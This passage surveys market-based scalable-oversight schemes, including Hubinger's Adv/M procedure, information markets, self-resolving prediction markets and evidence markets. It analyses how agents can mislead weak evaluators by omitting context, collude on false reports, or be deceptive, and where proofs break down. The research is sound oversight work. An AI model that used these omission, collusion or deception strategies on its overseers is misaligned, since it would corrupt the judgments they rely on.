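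Suppose there are 1,000 coins, 600 of them heads, and room for ten arguments. If Adv does choose at random, the judge will see six heads on average and estimate 6 + 990/2 = 501. M's best opening prediction is therefore 501, although M has access to the true number, 600. After that, each head raises M's prediction by about 0.4 and each tail lowers it by about 0.6. Adv earns a reward every time, and even the last coin changes M's prediction.

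A cleverer judge could avoid this. If heads count as 1 and tails as 0, the task is to add up a list, and a judge who listened only to Hubinger's two kinds of argument would get 600. The reviewer agreed that such a strategy exists for the coins, but did not think a judge could find one for every question people might ask.

More room for arguments might not help either. If Adv could reveal every coin, M could report 600 from the beginning, but then Adv would never get any reward. The reviewer suggested that Adv would do better to reveal a random coin on some steps and nothing on others. M could then never predict with certainty what the judge would see, so Adv could expect some reward at every step.

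Hubinger replied that such an Adv is not myopic in the sense he needs. His Adv takes M as it is and chooses the argument that shifts M's prediction furthest. An Adv that stays unpredictable instead relies on how its own behavior shapes M during training, even if it optimizes only the reward for the current step. Hubinger compares his version to causal decision theory, in which an agent considers only what its action will cause. Some rival theories also let the agent consider how others may have predicted its choice. He insists on the narrower kind of myopia because he thinks an agent that reasons in the broader way could still be deceptive.

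The reviewer then asked how anyone would train the narrower kind of myopia. Hubinger suggested starting with a reinforcement learning method that rewards each step separately and creates no incentive to look further. This doesn't guarantee the right kind, so he would add the oversight and cross-examination from his original proposal, though he admitted that nobody knows whether these would work. The reviewer thought the scheme breaks down at this point, and guessed that M would not learn to report the true number of heads even with unlimited data and computing power. The reviewer also considered simulating the coin example, but the exchange contains no results.

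### Whether M can come to rest

In the coin example, M's prediction may fail to settle even if Adv is myopic in Hubinger's sense. Suppose Adv has been revealing only tails. M learns to expect ten tails and predicts 495. Another tail would not move M, but a head would move it to 496, so Adv switches to heads. M then learns to expect ten heads and predicts 505, so Adv switches back to tails.

The reviewer's general worry was that whenever M predicts the judge well, Adv may gain by switching to different arguments. M and Adv have no fixed pair of strategies to settle on if, for every answer, including the true one, Adv can say something that would lead the judge to a different answer. The reviewer thought this likely.

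One of the reviewer's examples returns to the task of adding up numbers. Adv says that it picked 2 of 100 numbers at random, got 20 and 30, and so estimates the sum at about 2,500. In fact it chose two of the largest numbers, and the real sum is about 1,000. If the claim sways the judge even slightly, Adv has a reason to make it.

Hubinger argued that Adv will eventually stop using such an argument if another argument undoes its effect. The reviewer objected that this works only if every necessary argument fits in the transcript. Hubinger answered that Adv could quote M's prediction that the judge should not believe the claim. The reviewer agreed that this could settle any computable question in the limit, but only if the judge trusts M and training does not break, which were the assumptions in dispute.

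There may still be a stable state in which Adv chooses its arguments at random. With the coins, this happens if Adv reveals heads and tails equally often. Either one then moves M by 0.5, so Adv has no reason to change how often it reveals each. But M then opens at 500 whether there are 400 heads or 700, so its opening prediction is stable but contains no information about the coins.

Standard theory helps less with this question than it does with debate. In debate, one debater's gain is the other's loss, and the reviewer expected that models trained against each other in such a game could be proved to reach an equilibrium. Adv has to ignore the future even though its arguments change what it will face next, so its situation is neither an ordinary game nor an ordinary planning problem. Hubinger's proofs show what M must predict at a point where Adv has nothing left to gain, but not whether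 training reaches that point. Gho and colleagues assume an answer to this question, which the exchange left unresolved, when they assert that prices converge to a collective belief about the truth.

M can also settle too easily. A commenter, Ofer, imagined a first argument that convinces the judge of something false and persuades them to stop reading. M's prediction would then stay the same for the rest of the run, because the judge wouldn't read anything Adv added. Ofer noted that debate seems to have the same weakness.

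### Questions slower to settle than any in training

Suppose M has learned to predict the judge's settled opinion on every question in its training. One commenter asked what would happen if someone then gave M a question that would take the judge far longer to settle. The commenter compared this to asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea. People have argued about that for centuries since, and still don't fully understand, for example, whether it is rational to vote.

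If every training run ends after a fixed number of rounds, M learns to predict the judge's opinion at the cutoff. On a slow question, that opinion may depend mostly on the judge's background and temperament. The cutoff would do less harm if judges stayed uncertain until they had heard enough, but the commenter doubted that most people can.

Hubinger intends each run to continue until M's prediction has settled. Developers would therefore have to leave questions that take too long out of training, and hope that M applies what it has learned to those questions too. Hubinger said he could not predict whether it would, because that depends on facts about neural networks that nobody knows yet. He guessed that scaling up current methods would produce a deceptive model. If the model was not deceptive, he expected it to pursue some odd substitute for the judge's settled opinion.

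He also considered the more hopeful case in which M does try to report the judge's opinion after some number of rounds. He thought M might then average over many possible stopping points, with exponentially less weight on later ones. That would not help much with a question that takes the judge many rounds to settle. If the average stopping point were 10 rounds and the judge needed 100 to settle, the settled opinion would get only about 1/22,000 of the weight, and nearly all of M's answer would come from opinions the judge would later revise.

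The commenter was thinking of urgent decisions with very high stakes, such as whether to join an AI-run system of government or how to respond to extortion by a hostile superintelligence. Hubinger preferred to put off such irreversible decisions for as long as possible, though he accepted that this might not be possible. He also hoped that more capable AI systems would give better advice, if people found a way to make them report honestly what they know.

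## How can a market reward context that weakens a persuasive claim?

In Hubinger's procedure, Adv keeps its reward for a misleading argument even when the next argument exposes it. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) proposes waiting until the discussion is over and then paying for each contribution according to what it turned out to be worth. The proposal starts from markets in which people buy and sell information, where buyers face a more basic problem.

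### The buyer's inspection paradox

Kenneth Arrow pointed out in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that a buyer cannot know what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. Economists call this the buyer's inspection paradox. It would disappear if the seller kept full legal control over how people used the information, but Arrow thought that no law could achieve this. He expected buyers to rely on rough guides instead, such as the average value of similar information in the past.

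*Conditional Recall* (2025) explains that when buyers pay the average price, sellers of unusually valuable information get a bad deal and leave. This lowers the average, so more sellers leave until only worthless information remains. The paper traces the problem to the buyer's inability to forget. A buyer who could read the information, decide whether to buy it and then reliably forget it would not have to guess its value, and the seller would not have to fear theft.

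Unlike a person, a language model can forget on demand, because software can delete text from its working memory. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated marketplace, called the Information Bazaar, that relies on this. A conference version, *Redesigning Information Markets in the Era of Language Models* (Weiss, Rahaman and colleagues), followed in October 2024.

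### How the Information Bazaar works

A person gives a question and a budget to a buyer agent, which posts a request. Vendor agents search their documents and reply with priced passages, including the full text. The buyer agent ranks the offers and shows the best three to a language model, which decides what to buy. The agent then erases every passage it declined. It can return to the market with follow-up questions based on the passages it bought, and its final answer draws only on purchased passages.

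Rahaman and colleagues stocked the market with passages from 725 research papers about language models. Each passage had a fixed price, averaging about $10 in play money, based on how often other researchers had cited the paper's first author. Llama 2 (70B), an openly available model, wrote the 110 questions, each to fit a particular passage. The researchers call this the gold passage because it contains a satisfactory answer.

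In one experiment, models chose between the gold passage and two other relevant passages. They saw either the full text or only the titles of the paper and section. The table gives the percentage change in each kind of purchase when models could read the full text.

| What the model bought | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the gold passage | +17.24 | +4.79 | +18.34 |
| Gold and others | +1.38 | +3.83 | −13.06 |
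| Only others | −14.75 | −3.45 | −6.65 |
| Nothing | −6.90 | −6.71 | +3.63 |

Inspection helped all three models, but in different ways. GPT-4 mostly stopped buying the wrong passages. Llama 2 mostly stopped buying extra passages alongside the gold one, and adding its first two figures together shows that it obtained the gold passage only about 5% more often. If the figures are percentage points and cover every possible purchase, the changes for each model should sum to zero. They don't quite, so the figures are approximate.

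The models' buying decisions were also inconsistent. Over 30 questions, Rahaman and colleagues raised the price of the gold passage from $0 to $80 while the alternatives stayed at $10. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 increasingly switched to the alternatives, as one would expect, but Llama 2 avoided the gold passage when it was very cheap. The order of the offers also affected all three models' choices. Llama 2 favoured the last passage, for instance, and GPT-3.5 was strongly biased against the first. When two passages said the same thing in different words, GPT-3.5 often bought both unless the researchers first had it write an argument between a character who wanted the best information and one who wanted to save money.

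Rahaman and colleagues then compared whole answers from Llama 2 agents, with GPT-4 as the evaluator. Larger budgets, from $10 to $200, led to better answers. For the same amount spent, answers tended to be better when the agent could read before buying. Without that inspection, they stopped improving after about $50. Two people checked 50 of GPT-4's verdicts and agreed with it about as often as they agreed with each other.

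The results show that a model makes more sensible purchases when it can read what is for sale, which is useful but provides little evidence about oversight. The vendors had fixed prices and did not try to mislead anyone. The evaluator also saw a reference answer, which could come from GPT-4, so the experiment did not test whether a buyer can get the truth from sellers who know more than the evaluator.

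Rahaman and colleagues also tried to prove that inspection never lowers a buyer's expected utility. Their proof assumes that reading an item cannot make it less desirable, but in their experiment all three models bought the other passages alone less often after reading them. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give a corrected proof that reading first never lowers the expected utility of a buyer who updates rationally and can decline to buy, provided reading is free.

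### Making the buyer forget

In the simulation, the marketplace controls the buyer's memory. Real sellers would need some other guarantee that the buyer forgets what it doesn't buy. In the model in *NDAI Agreements* (2025), an inventor who expects the buyer to take the idea without paying discloses nothing. The paper proposes that both sides send AI agents to negotiate inside a trusted execution environment, which is hardware that hides a program's data from everyone outside it. According to *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026), the hardware provably deletes the record of the negotiation if the agents reach no deal.

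Even with perfect deletion, the decision to buy can reveal something about the information. In an example from the forum post *Reinforcement Learning from Information Bazaar Feedback*, a buyer is much more likely to pay for evidence that Bigfoot exists than for evidence that it doesn't, so anyone who sees the purchase can guess what the evidence showed. The post suggests that this matters less when the market is used to train a model, because the developer controls who receives which information.

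### Why reading the claim is not enough

A person who rates a model's answers during training reads each answer before scoring it, so the inspection paradox doesn't arise. But the answer may still leave out something that would change the score. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show with a small example that payment for inspected information can reward such an omission.

Their abstract example can be applied to the supplement from Hubinger's procedure. A buyer thinks there is a 10% chance that the supplement shortens colds. A seller knows that a trial found an effect, and learning this alone would raise the buyer's probability to 40%. The seller also knows that participants could tell whether they were taking the supplement. If the buyer learned both facts, the probability would be 20%.

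The buyer has to state a probability, and its payoff follows the logarithmic scoring rule (with a = 0 and b = 1). The paper defines the ex-post value of information as the improvement that the buyer expects after reading it. The trial alone is worth

0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) = 0.311,

while both facts together are worth

0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) = 0.044.

These values are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The paper instead gives the first value as ln(0.4) − ln(0.1), or 1.39, but that is the gain only if the event occurs. A seller who is paid the ex-post value earns seven times as much by mentioning the trial without its flaw as by disclosing both.

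A suspicious buyer might treat the seller's silence as evidence. In the paper's full set of probabilities, the context could also have been favourable, which would have raised the buyer's probability to 0.5. A seller with favourable context would have mentioned it, since the two facts together would have been worth 0.511. If the buyer knows that the seller has the context, silence therefore suggests that it is unfavourable. The buyer in the paper learns only from the facts it receives. An overseer often couldn't make this inference, because it wouldn't know which facts the AI agent has.

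### Paying for what survives

The marginal value mechanism delays payment until nobody has anything more to add. Copies of a model take turns to contribute information. After each contribution, the evaluator notes which action they would take if the discussion stopped there. At the end, they use everything they have heard to work out how much each contribution improved that choice. The nth agent's reward is

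Rₙ = E[U(aₙ) − U(aₙ₋₁) | everything said] − cₙ,

where aₙ is the action that the evaluator would have taken after n contributions, U is how good an action really is, and cₙ is the cost of the nth contribution.

Suppose one agent mentions the trial and another then mentions its flaw. The evaluator finishes at 0.2, so the mechanism uses that probability to value both steps. If the contributions are free, mentioning the trial earns

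0.2 ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.8 ln(0.6/0.9) = −0.047,

and mentioning the flaw earns

0.2 ln(0.2/0.4) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.6) = 0.092.

Given the full story, the evaluator would have done better staying at 0.1 than moving to 0.4, so the agent that mentioned only the trial gets a negative reward. The agent that corrected the mistake gets a positive reward, even though it made the evaluator less confident that the supplement works. Before rounding, the two rewards add up to 0.044, the value of the full story.

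An agent that goes first and expects a reply can compare its options:

| The first agent mentions | Best reply by the next agent | First agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (the discussion ends) | 0 |
| Only the trial | The flaw, which earns 0.092 | −0.047 |
| Only the flaw | The trial, which earns 0.064 | −0.019 |
| Both | Nothing | +0.044 |

It earns the most by telling the full story at once. The penalty for leaving out the flaw depends on how far the partial story misleads the evaluator. If the trial had raised the evaluator's probability only to 0.3, mentioning the trial without the flaw would still have earned 0.019, less than the full story but more than silence.

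Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh present the mechanism as a generalisation of Hubinger's procedure beyond yes-or-no forecasts. It also resembles Hanson's market scoring rule. With logarithmic payments and free contributions, each agent earns what Hanson's rule would pay it on average if the evaluator's final probability were correct. This reliance on the final probability is a weakness, because if the discussion ends on a false belief, the mechanism will reward the agents who led the evaluator to it and charge those who resisted.

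### What the equilibrium theorem promises

The paper's main theorem describes a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which every agent makes its best choice at every point, given how later agents would respond. The first agent gives an answer that no later agent can profitably add to, and the others say nothing. If several answers qualify, the first agent picks the one that looks most valuable to the evaluator.

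The agent therefore still tries to impress the evaluator, but it can choose only among answers that would survive a challenge. As in debate, the threat of a reply constrains the agent, so a well-trained model would rarely need a second speaker. This would be convenient because users could question one copy of the model.

The theorem relies on strong assumptions:

- All the agents are copies with the same information. An agent cannot count on others missing a flaw that it has noticed. But if the model has never learned that the trial was flawed, no copy can point it out.
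- The agents and the evaluator start from the same prior probabilities, and the evaluator updates them correctly. A judge who trusts personal stories more than clinical trials is outside the theorem.
- Agents choose which facts to reveal but cannot falsify them. The paper suggests treating a possible lie as the fact that an agent made a certain statement, so the evaluator has to know how much such statements are worth as evidence.
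- There is no fixed last agent, because a fixed group could collude to raise their total reward.

The proof works backwards from later agents to earlier ones, so it also requires the discussion to reach a point where nobody can profit by continuing. Like Hubinger's proofs, it does not show that training would produce agents that play this way.

### When the truth is too expensive to defend

Even with all these assumptions, the mechanism can suppress a true claim. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give an example with two actions, A and B. The evaluator initially prefers A. One fact shows that B is better, another seems to refute it, and a third overturns the refutation. B is in fact worth 1 more than A. The first two facts are cheap, but the third costs 100.

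If an agent presents the fact that favours B, another can earn about 1 by presenting the refutation. Defending B against the refutation would improve the decision by 1 but cost 100, so an agent that did so would lose 99. No agent will do that, so the refutation goes unanswered and the first agent loses about 1. Because it expects this loss, it says nothing, and the evaluator chooses A.

The cost matters only relative to what is at stake. If choosing B were worth 150 more than A, the defender would earn 50, the refutation would no longer be profitable, and the first agent could safely speak. The authors therefore hope to prove, but have not yet proved, that the evaluator never loses more than some measure of the cost of defending the right answer. Such a limit would still allow many errors, because raising a doubt about a trial takes one sentence, while answering it may take another trial.

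### Taking advice on what to buy

The marginal value mechanism suits training, where copies of one model produce information on request. For markets in which different sellers already have information and can retrieve it easily, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose the Recursive Inspection Protocol. They observe that sellers can also offer information that helps a buyer decide whether to buy other information. Before the buyer's agent pays for the trial result, another seller can offer the agent the fact about the flaw. A buyer that has read both should pay no more than 0.044 for the pair, however impressive the trial looked by itself.

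The obvious way to build such a market is to apply the Information Bazaar to itself, which the paper calls successive inspection. Each purchase has its own round of advice, which the buyer uses only for that purchase. This method goes wrong when the advice also matters to the original decision.

In the paper's example, a buyer chooses between eating raw legumes, boiled legumes and rice. Boiled legumes are best, rice is somewhat unhealthy and raw legumes are toxic. Sellers offer two facts, that legumes are toxic and that rice is unhealthy. Another seller offers advice on which of these facts to buy, namely that boiling removes the toxins. Under successive inspection, the buyer no longer has this advice when it chooses the food, so the best it can do is buy the warning about legumes and eat rice, even if all the information is free.

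The Recursive Inspection Protocol lets the buyer keep whatever it has bought at every level. Its agent begins at the deepest level, where it can see all the offers, and buys the fact about boiling. With that fact still in memory, it considers the two facts about food and buys both. Finally, it forgets any offers it declined and chooses boiled legumes. When making each purchase, the agent takes into account all the later decisions that the purchase might affect. The paper models this as an imperfect-recall game, in which a player can lose information it once had.

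They prove that the protocol is "ex-ante superior" to any alternative that obeys the same rule against using information without paying for it. This means that, before knowing what sellers will offer, the buyer expects the protocol to leave it at least as well off, after paying for the information, as any such alternative would.

The guarantee applies to the average over possible offers, so a buyer may still regret a particular purchase. In hindsight, making the right choice without buying the information that led to it would always have been cheaper. For the same reason, the paper explicitly rejects the stronger claim that the protocol's purchases are the best possible given all the information on offer.

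The theorem also takes the offers as given and compares only what a buyer might do with them. It therefore doesn't prove that anyone will offer the fact about the flaw, although a seller who can charge for it has a reason to. The theorem leaves out the cost of reading offers, which could be considerable if each purchase leads to another round of advice. *Reinforcement Learning from Information Bazaar Feedback* deals with this cost by making sellers bid for the buyer's attention. The buyer considers an offer only if the bid exceeds the cost of processing it, and keeps the bid even if it doesn't buy.

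Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh have built infonomy-server, a working server for the protocol. Users post questions, people or bots offer answers at a price, and a language model inspects the offers and can consult the market again before it buys. They suggest using it for product inspections, fact-checks on social media posts and evidence for forecasters. They report no experiment on whether buyers form more accurate beliefs, and they did not train a model with the marginal value mechanism. Pallavi Sudhir lists reinforcement learning from this kind of market among his current projects.

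## How can a market pay out when nobody can check the answer?

Markets can serve oversight only if the operator can settle them without knowing the outcome, while still rewarding honesty. To do this, Hubinger's procedure uses a judge's final opinion, and the marginal value mechanism uses an evaluator's final belief. Both therefore depend on someone who may know much less than the agents.

Occasional checks would solve part of the problem. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 ways to pay for reports that nobody can verify, and points out that a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty if the overseer checks only some of the answers. An overseer who can check one question in 20 could pay 20 times as much for that one and nothing for the others. This works only if the agents cannot guess which questions the overseer will check. It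 does not work for questions that nobody can check, such as what would have happened under a policy that a government rejected.

### Paying agents to predict each other

Peer prediction scores an agent's report against the reports of other agents. The simplest kind pays two agents if their answers match. In Lehmann's example, two players label a picture of an animal. One recognises an Iberian lynx but writes only "lynx", doubting that the other player will recognise the species. Paying for matches therefore encourages agents to report what they expect others to know, but an overseer also wants information that only one agent has.

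A scheme that Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser published in 2005 takes account of how agents form their beliefs. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each agent has a private clue that is right 70% of the time. An agent whose clue points to "true" should expect a 58% chance that another agent's clue does too (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). The operator treats a report of "true" as a 58% forecast that the other agent will also report "true", and pays for that forecast by the logarithmic rule. To do this, the operator has to know all these numbers. With a = b = 1, and if the other agent is honest, an honest report earns 0.32 on average and a false one 0.27.

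Unfortunately, two agents who always report "true" each earn 0.46. Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment in which Gao and colleagues had people play a simple game of this kind over many rounds. The players soon coordinated on false reports that paid better, while people paid a fixed fee were more truthful. The players could see the possible earnings, which made collusion easy, and honest reporting took no effort, so there was none for a reward to encourage. But AI agents in training would also play the same game many times.

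A 2021 study by Karger and colleagues, which Lehmann also reviews, had better results. The researchers divided 1,284 people into three groups and gave them ten forecasting tasks. One group earned more the better they predicted the forecasts of a separate panel of unusually accurate forecasters. They did better than the group without such an incentive and about as well as the group scored against the true outcomes. Lehmann suggests that they may have been honest because they expected the panel to be close to the truth.

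### A market that settles on its last report

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, design a market in which the reference is better informed by construction. The last agent to report has seen every earlier report, so its forecast takes the place of the outcome. The market runs as follows:

1. The operator announces an opening probability.
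2. Agents arrive one at a time. Each has some private information, sees all the earlier reports and states a probability. No agent reports twice.
3. After each report, the market closes with a fixed probability α.
4. When it closes, the last report becomes the reference, and the last k agents receive a flat fee.
5. The operator scores every earlier agent on whether its report predicted the reference better than the report before it did.

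If the reference is r, an agent that changes the forecast from q₀ to q receives

r ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀)).

Srinivasan and colleagues call this the cross-entropy market scoring rule, after cross-entropy, a measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts another. The rule averages Hanson's logarithmic rule over the two outcomes, using the reference's probabilities as weights.

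Suppose an agent raises the forecast from 0.5 to 0.7. If the reference turns out to be 0.8, the agent receives

0.8 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.3/0.5) = +0.167.

If the reference is 0.4, the agent receives

0.4 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.6 ln(0.3/0.5) = −0.172.

The trade breaks even at a reference of about 0.60. The operator can also run the market as an ordinary LMSR in which each share pays the reference probability instead of 1 or 0. At a reference of 0.8, the 84.7 shares from the earlier LMSR example would pay 67.8, for a profit of 16.7.

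### Why the reference has to know more

An agent that can influence the reference may gain by lying. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, the market opens at 0.5 and the first agent receives one of two private signals. One is common and lowers the agent's estimate to 0.49, and the other is rare and raises it to 0.99. The next agent knows almost nothing and will serve as the reference. If the first agent gets the common signal and honestly reports 0.49, it earns almost nothing. If it reports 0.99 instead, the next agent believes it and reports about the same, and the first agent earns about 0.64.

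The remedy is to put enough other agents between the liar and the reference. Their private information outweighs the lie, until the liar can expect the reference to be close to what the liar truly believes. The paper gives a formula for a sufficient number of agents, k. If every agent has a yes-or-no clue that is right 70% of the time, six later agents are enough to make honesty the best choice. If some clues are right 90% of the time and others only 60%, the formula gives about 300. Fewer might be enough in practice, but the design suits a large pool of agents better than a small one.

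The last k agents receive a flat fee whatever they report, and the random closing time keeps them from knowing that they are among the last k. If k is 6 and the operator wants to score 20 agents on average, α should be 1/26. Each agent's report then has a 79% chance of affecting its payment.

An operator with k trusted agents can place them at the end. This version seems the most natural for oversight, because a few trusted people or models could discipline many untrusted ones. But each trusted agent must have some information of its own about the question, and a weak overseer may have none.

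### What the proof assumes

The main theorem states that honest reporting is a strict perfect Bayesian equilibrium. An agent that expects all the others to be honest, and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, expects to lose by lying. The theorem assumes that:

- all agents are rational and want only to maximise their expected payment, and they know this about each other;
- they start from the same prior probabilities;
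- different private signals lead to different beliefs, so later agents can work out from a report what its author knew;
- the signals are independent given the truth;
- every signal carries some minimum of information, and none is close to conclusive.

It was already doubtful that language models trained on much the same text are independent, and this market relies on their independence more than an ordinary one does. When an ordinary market settles, traders who share a misconception lose money. This market never checks the answer, so nothing corrects them. Suppose an agent has good reason to think a popular claim is only 20% likely to be true, but expects later agents to move the final forecast to 0.9. It would lose 0.78 by lowering the forecast from 0.5 to 0.2 and gain 0.37 by raising it to 0.9, so it does better to go along with the popular view than to report its own.

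The agents must also have no other stake in the result, as with any proper scoring rule. That is a strong assumption for an AI agent whose own plan is under review.

### Agreement without information

Even if every assumption holds, agents may settle on an answer that contains no information. If each agent expects everyone after it to report 0.9 regardless of what they know, its own best report is 0.9. Everyone reporting 0.9 is therefore also an equilibrium, though the agents earn little from it. The first agent earns 0.37 for moving the forecast from 0.5 to 0.9, and the other scored agents earn nothing because they leave the forecast unchanged.

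Honesty pays better than false agreement here, unlike in the simple game above. An agent whose information justifies a move from 0.5 to 0.7 expects to earn 0.082 if the others are honest, the same as in an ordinary LMSR market with b = 1. However, a lone agent cannot lead the group back to honesty, and it has little reason to try if finding the information costs more than 0.082. Srinivasan and colleagues leave the cost of effort to later work.

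In another equilibrium, all the agents swap "true" and "false", which pays exactly as well as honesty. Srinivasan and colleagues think agents are extremely unlikely to coordinate on this. That is reasonable for unrelated agents, but less certain for copies of one model.

In 2020 Ahlstrom-Vij proposed a simpler design for a market that settles on its own price. An ordinary market closes at a random moment, and each share pays the closing price. Ahlstrom-Vij hoped that traders without a clear strategy would default to telling the truth. Lehmann objects that such a market is a bubble with no fundamental value, because a share is worth only what traders expect other traders to think it is worth.

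The market of Srinivasan and colleagues avoids some features of a bubble. Each agent takes part only once, so nobody can buy shares early and resell them to a more optimistic trader. An agent that repeats the current forecast expects no reward if the reference is honest. Several independent reports also separate each scored agent from the reference. But the price isn't tied to anything outside the agents' reports, so although the design makes honesty self-consistent, it doesn't rule out a shared error.

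Srinivasan and colleagues tested none of this on people or AI models, and call such tests the most important next step. Lehmann mentions a market on whether psychology experiments would replicate. Its organisers settled it at the final prices because the replications took too long. The market predicted 75% of the results correctly, but the traders had expected to be paid according to the real results, so its success is no evidence for markets that settle themselves.

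### Settling on evidence instead of opinions

*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) ties the price to evidence that outsiders can inspect. Traders may submit evidence along with their trades, and the collected evidence determines who gets paid. The paper's main example is a market on which of several AI models is best at a certain task. Each piece of evidence in this market is a test question with its answer, and it counts in favor of every model that answers correctly.

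The market closes once it has accepted K pieces of evidence. Each option's score is the fraction of the evidence that supports it. The operator then picks the winner at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(score/τ), where τ is a constant called the temperature. Suppose model A answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and model B answers 50. A wins with probability 0.88 at τ = 0.1 and 0.55 at τ = 1.

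The operator uses a lottery because a trader who has bet on A might hide questions that A gets wrong. Raising the lottery's temperature, τ, makes hiding them less useful. Hossain and colleagues prove that a trader who holds m of the K pieces of evidence can shift the lottery's probabilities by at most m/(τK) in total by withholding evidence. If the trader holds 10 of 100 pieces and τ = 1, the limit is 0.1, or 0.05 for each of two options.

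Payments follow the LMSR, except that b (the market's depth, or liquidity) falls as the quality of the accumulated evidence rises. Suppose the forecast is 0.5 for each of two options, and a trader leaves it unchanged but submits evidence that lowers b from 100 to 90. The old forecast would have scored 100 ln(0.5) and the new one scores 90 ln(0.5), so the trader gains 6.9 whichever option wins. If the forecast for one option were 0.9, the same evidence would earn only 3.3 on average. Traders therefore earn the most for evidence when the market is most uncertain. The operator can still lose at most 69.3, the limit set by the opening value of b.

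Lower liquidity also gives the shares already sold more influence on the price. In the version with shares, a price of 0.70 would rise to about 0.72 when b fell from 100 to 90, even if the new evidence favoured the other option. The price would stay there until somebody traded on that evidence.

Honest forecasts and full disclosure are exactly optimal if the market eventually settles on a known outcome, but only approximately optimal if it settles on its own evidence. In the second case, for any small ε, the operator can choose a temperature high enough that no trader gains more than ε by withholding evidence.

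This guarantee can make the price almost useless. With two options, an opening b of 100 and a trader who holds a tenth of the evidence, the paper's formula requires a temperature of about 42 to keep the gain from withholding below 1. Model A would then win with probability 0.501, despite leading by 70 correct answers to 50. The formula covers the worst case, so a much lower temperature may be safe in practice. Hossain and colleagues accept that large traders make the result less sharp, but say the organiser can ignore the lottery and look directly at which model scored higher. The overseer would then be relying on the evidence, and the market would mainly be a way to collect it.

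### What rests on the model judge

The proofs assume that traders may withhold evidence but cannot invent it, and that somebody measures its quality correctly. Hossain and colleagues use a language model to judge whether each piece is relevant, correct and new. When the evidence also settles the market, a trader who gets fabricated evidence accepted is paid for it and has a better chance of winning the bet.

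Traders can bid a stake for the right to challenge the judge's decision, and the winner writes a counter-argument. The same judge then decides again after reading its first explanation and the counter-argument. If it reverses its decision, the challenger recovers the stake and receives a small reward. Otherwise, the challenger loses the stake. Traders therefore have a reason to report mistakes that the judge will recognise once someone points them out, but not mistakes that it will repeat. They could also earn the reward by persuading the judge to reverse a correct decision.

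Hossain and colleagues considered having traders check each other's evidence through peer prediction, but a trader with money on A would want to approve only evidence that favours A. They acknowledge that the judge remains a central point of failure and expect better models to make fewer errors. The paper is purely theoretical, so it does not test how often a judge would accept false evidence.

The design also suits comparing AI models better than deciding whether the supplement shortens colds. Anyone can run two models on a test question and compare their answers with the accepted one, but someone has to judge what a medical trial shows. The scores also count every accepted piece of evidence equally, so three small trials with different participants but the same flaw could outweigh one large, careful trial.

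### How accurately AI systems resolve markets

Ordinary prediction markets can be used to test AI judges because their outcomes eventually become public. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, asked three language models to settle 1,189 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, an American exchange for bets on events. All three read the same search results. They either voted independently or read each other's reasoning and could then change their answers.

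| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B alone | 81.24% |
| OpenAI model alone | 82.34% |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 82.42% |
| Independent majority vote | 82.93% |
| Independent vote weighted by confidence | 83.43% |
| Vote after reading each other's reasoning | 76.11% |

The thesis calls the OpenAI model GPT-5 nano in its text and GPT-4o in its results tables. All three models are much weaker than the best models of 2026. Always answering "no" would have been right on 59% of the questions.

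The best vote beat the best single model by about 12 questions, which could be chance. The harm from discussion is much clearer. Of the 1,170 questions that both methods answered, 117 were answered correctly only by independent voting and 37 only by discussion. Kota attributes this to confident but mistaken models persuading the others. The result is discouraging for any market whose judge hears appeals, though these models had no reward for exposing errors and no penalty for making them.

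Accuracy also varied by subject, from about 93% on sports to 58% on companies under the weighted vote. All three models agreed with high confidence on 47% of the questions, and they were right on 97.87% of those. Kota proposes settling those questions automatically and sending the rest to people. That is sensible for an exchange, whose staff can investigate a disputed result, but it does not help an overseer who cannot answer the remaining questions.

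Errors by the resolver also distort the prices that traders set beforehand. Suppose the resolver gets one question in six wrong, whichever answer is true. Traders who are 95% sure of a claim should value a share at only 0.95 × 5/6 + 0.05 × 1/6 = 0.80. If they can predict which wrong answer the resolver will give, they will bet on that answer.

Kota distinguishes forecasting a question from resolving it, which means finding out what has already happened. The models got about one question in six wrong, even though they could usually draw on published reports of the event. The people with the medical question have no such report to give a resolver, and no later outcome to measure its accuracy against.

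## How much did accuracy rise over a single answer in the two-agent experiments?

Few people have run the experiments that Hubinger called for. Holmes's course project, published in June 2024, won the course's scalable oversight prize, but Holmes describes it as a toy implementation that does not test how effective the proposal is.

In *From Competition to Coordination* (November 2025), Gho and colleagues had a model argue with itself in the roles of market maker and trader. Averaged across all their results, final answers were about 3.8 percentage points more accurate than first answers. The gain of "up to 10%" in the abstract is the best average for one family of models on one test.

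### One model in both roles

Gho and colleagues gave the same model two prompts, one for each role. A run on one question goes as follows:

1. The market-maker model reads the question and gives a claim, its reasoning and a probability between 0 and 1.
2. The trader reads all three and writes a one-sentence argument.
3. The market-maker model reads the argument and gives a new claim, reasoning and probability.
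4. The second and third steps repeat until the last three probabilities lie within 0.2 of each other, or until the market-maker model has given ten judgments.

The claim must be one of two fixed statements, such as that an action is morally wrong or that it is acceptable. The prompt also includes a dictionary that explains the numbers in words. For example, 0.0 means certainty that the action is acceptable.

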